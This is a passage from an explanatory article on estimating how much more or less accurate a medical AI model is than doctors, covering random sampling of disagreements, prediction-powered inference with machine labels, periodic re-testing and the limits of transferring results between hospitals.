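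Checking a random sample of the unchecked cases solves this problem. The hospital could obtain answers for all 120 patients that only the radiologist flagged and for a random 20 of the 80 that only the model flagged, counting each of the 20 four times. If 45 of the 120 and 12 of the 20 had the disease, the model would be correct on an estimated 75 + 48 = 123 patients and the radiologist on 45 + 32 = 77, a gap of +2.3 points. Sampling only 20 of the 80 adds about 0.75 points of standard error.

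Choi and colleagues use the same principle to measure the accuracy of one language model. They group its answers by the model's stated confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. The method works even if the stated confidence is inaccurate. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in their estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they took the same number from every group.

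### Adding machine labels

Experts' time limits how many reference answers a hospital can collect, but software can often produce more with little effort. For instance, a program could read patients' later medical records and infer who had a fracture, though some of its answers would be wrong. In each real task in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals calculated from uncorrected machine predictions did not contain the true value.

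Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of trusted answers to correct a large set of machine answers. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, write it out for the difference between two systems, and the same formula works for a model and a person. For each case, let D be the model's correctness label minus the human's according to the experts, and let G be the same difference according to the machine. The estimate is

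gap = (average D on checked cases) + λ × (average G on unchecked cases − average G on checked cases)

The weight λ sets how much the machine labels count. At λ = 0, the formula uses only the experts' answers. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are badly biased, because the bias affects both averages of G equally and cancels out. The bias cancels only if the experts check a random sample of the same pool of cases.

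Suppose the pool has 10,000 scans and the experts cover a random 500. (As before, they only have to judge the 50 or so disagreements.) On the 500, the model leads by 1.2 points according to the experts and by 3.6 points according to the program. On the other 9,500, it leads by 4.0 points according to the program. The best weight is

λ = Cov(D, G) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(G))

where n is the number of checked cases and N the number of unchecked ones. If D and G have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, λ is 0.57 and the estimate is 1.2 + 0.57 × (4.0 − 3.6), or about +1.4 points. The variance is

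Var(D) / n × (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N))

where ρ is the correlation. The standard error falls from 1.41 points to 1.15, which the experts alone would have needed about 760 scans to achieve.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a study. When there are many more machine labels than trusted ones, using the machine labels reduces the number of trusted labels needed by a share of roughly ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of label. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the number by about 36%, and 0.3 by only 9%.

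The correlation ρ is between the two differences, so the machine's accuracy on agreed cases doesn't affect it. On a two-answer task, ρ is about 2r − 1, where r is the share of disagreements that the machine decides correctly. A machine that is right on 95% of all scans but only 65% of the disagreements has a ρ of about 0.3 and would save just 9% of the experts' work.

In the worst case, the machine labels come from the model being tested or a close copy of it. They would then match the model's answer in every disagreement, and the model's estimated lead would be 10 points. Prediction-powered inference would correct this bias, but the machine labels would save almost no work because they contain no information about which disagreements the model gets right.

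Other ways of using machine labels can be worse than doing without them. Choi and colleagues had language models mark one another's answers and calculated how many human labels it would take to correct for the judges' errors. Even under ideal conditions, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. One judge marked 84% of answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. With prediction-powered inference, a useless judge gets a weight near zero. According to *PPI++* (2023), which introduced the adjustable weight, the method is "essentially never worse" than using the trusted labels alone. But with very few trusted labels, the estimate of the weight, λ, is unreliable.

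### Repeating the check

A local result describes the model, staff and patients at the time of the test. Musgrove and colleagues warn that the data, the patients and the experts' standards can change over time, which would make figures from an earlier study less reliable.

The rate of disagreement is the easiest thing to monitor, because it needs no reference answers. It also limits the gap. If the model and the doctors disagree on 3% of cases, their accuracy can differ by at most 3 points. A rise from 10% to 14% would show that something had changed, but not whether the model or the doctors had become less accurate. A steady rate doesn't prove that the gap is steady either, because the model could go from being right in 115 of 200 disagreements to being right in 85.

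The hospital therefore needs new reference answers from time to time. If it tests 2,000 cases every quarter, the change in the gap from one quarter to the next has an interval of about ±2 points, so a 1-point decline would be hard to detect. Frequent testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the hospital compared each quarter with a fixed standard at the 5% level, it would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in three years if nothing had changed. It could lower the threshold for each test to 0.05 / 12, but it would then miss more real changes.

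When the vendor updates the model, the hospital can run the new version on stored cases that its doctors have already read, and obtain answers only for new disagreements. This is quick, but stored cases become less representative as patients and equipment change. Musgrove and colleagues add that regulators often don't allow developers to reuse a validation set for updated models, because information about the set may leak into the models' development.

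Once doctors use the model in their daily work, their answers no longer show how accurate they would be alone. To keep measuring the gap, a hospital would have to set aside a random share of cases for doctors to read without the model. A hospital with 40,000 scans a year would need 5% of them to get 2,000. If the model helps, those patients would get slightly worse care. To avoid this, the doctor could record an independent answer first and then see the model's output.

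### Whether a correction can replace a local test

A study presented in July 2026 gives a reason to doubt that a hospital can correct for a change in setting without a test of its own, even when the change is easy to describe, such as a new prevalence or a new mix of injuries. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examined whether a rule for combining human and AI forecasts, fitted on some topics, would work on another. One of their two data sets contained forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. They fitted a weighted sum of the human and AI forecasts on all topics but one and tested it on the remaining topic. For comparison, they fitted a second rule on half of that topic's own data.

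On experiments about immigration attitudes, the imported rule's average squared error was about six times the local rule's. On experiments about how framing an issue affects opinions, the two rules did about equally well. Byun and Wilder conclude that the relationship between human and AI forecasts can vary in ways that are "difficult to anticipate".

The evidence is only suggestive, because the study averaged about four experiments per topic and measured how well a combination of forecasts transfers, not the gap between them. In the other data set, from ForecastBench, the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514. Answering 50% to every question would give an error of 0.25, so the researchers may have matched forecasts to outcomes incorrectly.

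Even when a change is well described, a simple correction can miss some of its effects on people. For example, radiologists seem to miss more cancers when cancer is less common among the cases they read. The gap between human and model accuracy can also change when the mix of cases stays the same, as happened on ImageNetV2.

In the five-hospital example, the prediction for a sixth hospital has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If the human and model disagree on 10% of cases, a local test reaches the same precision with about 90 cases, and only the nine or so disagreements need reference answers. Even with results from any number of additional hospitals, the prediction would be only as precise as a local test of about 110 cases, because the real differences between hospitals would remain. When a local test needs so few reference answers, a hospital should get them.

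Corrections are still useful for deciding whether a local test is worth running. If a model leads by 20 points on every type of case and its lead has never varied by more than a few points between hospitals, a new hospital can be fairly confident that the model will lead there too. It can't be as confident if reweighting predicts a lead of only 2 points, because a variation of a few points could reverse it.

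When a disease is rare, a hospital may have to rely on larger studies elsewhere to estimate what share of cases the model and its own doctors each find. At a prevalence of 0.3%, 2,000 mammograms contain about six cancers, and it would take more than 33,000 to include 100. A single clinic can still measure how often the model and its radiologists raise false alarms.
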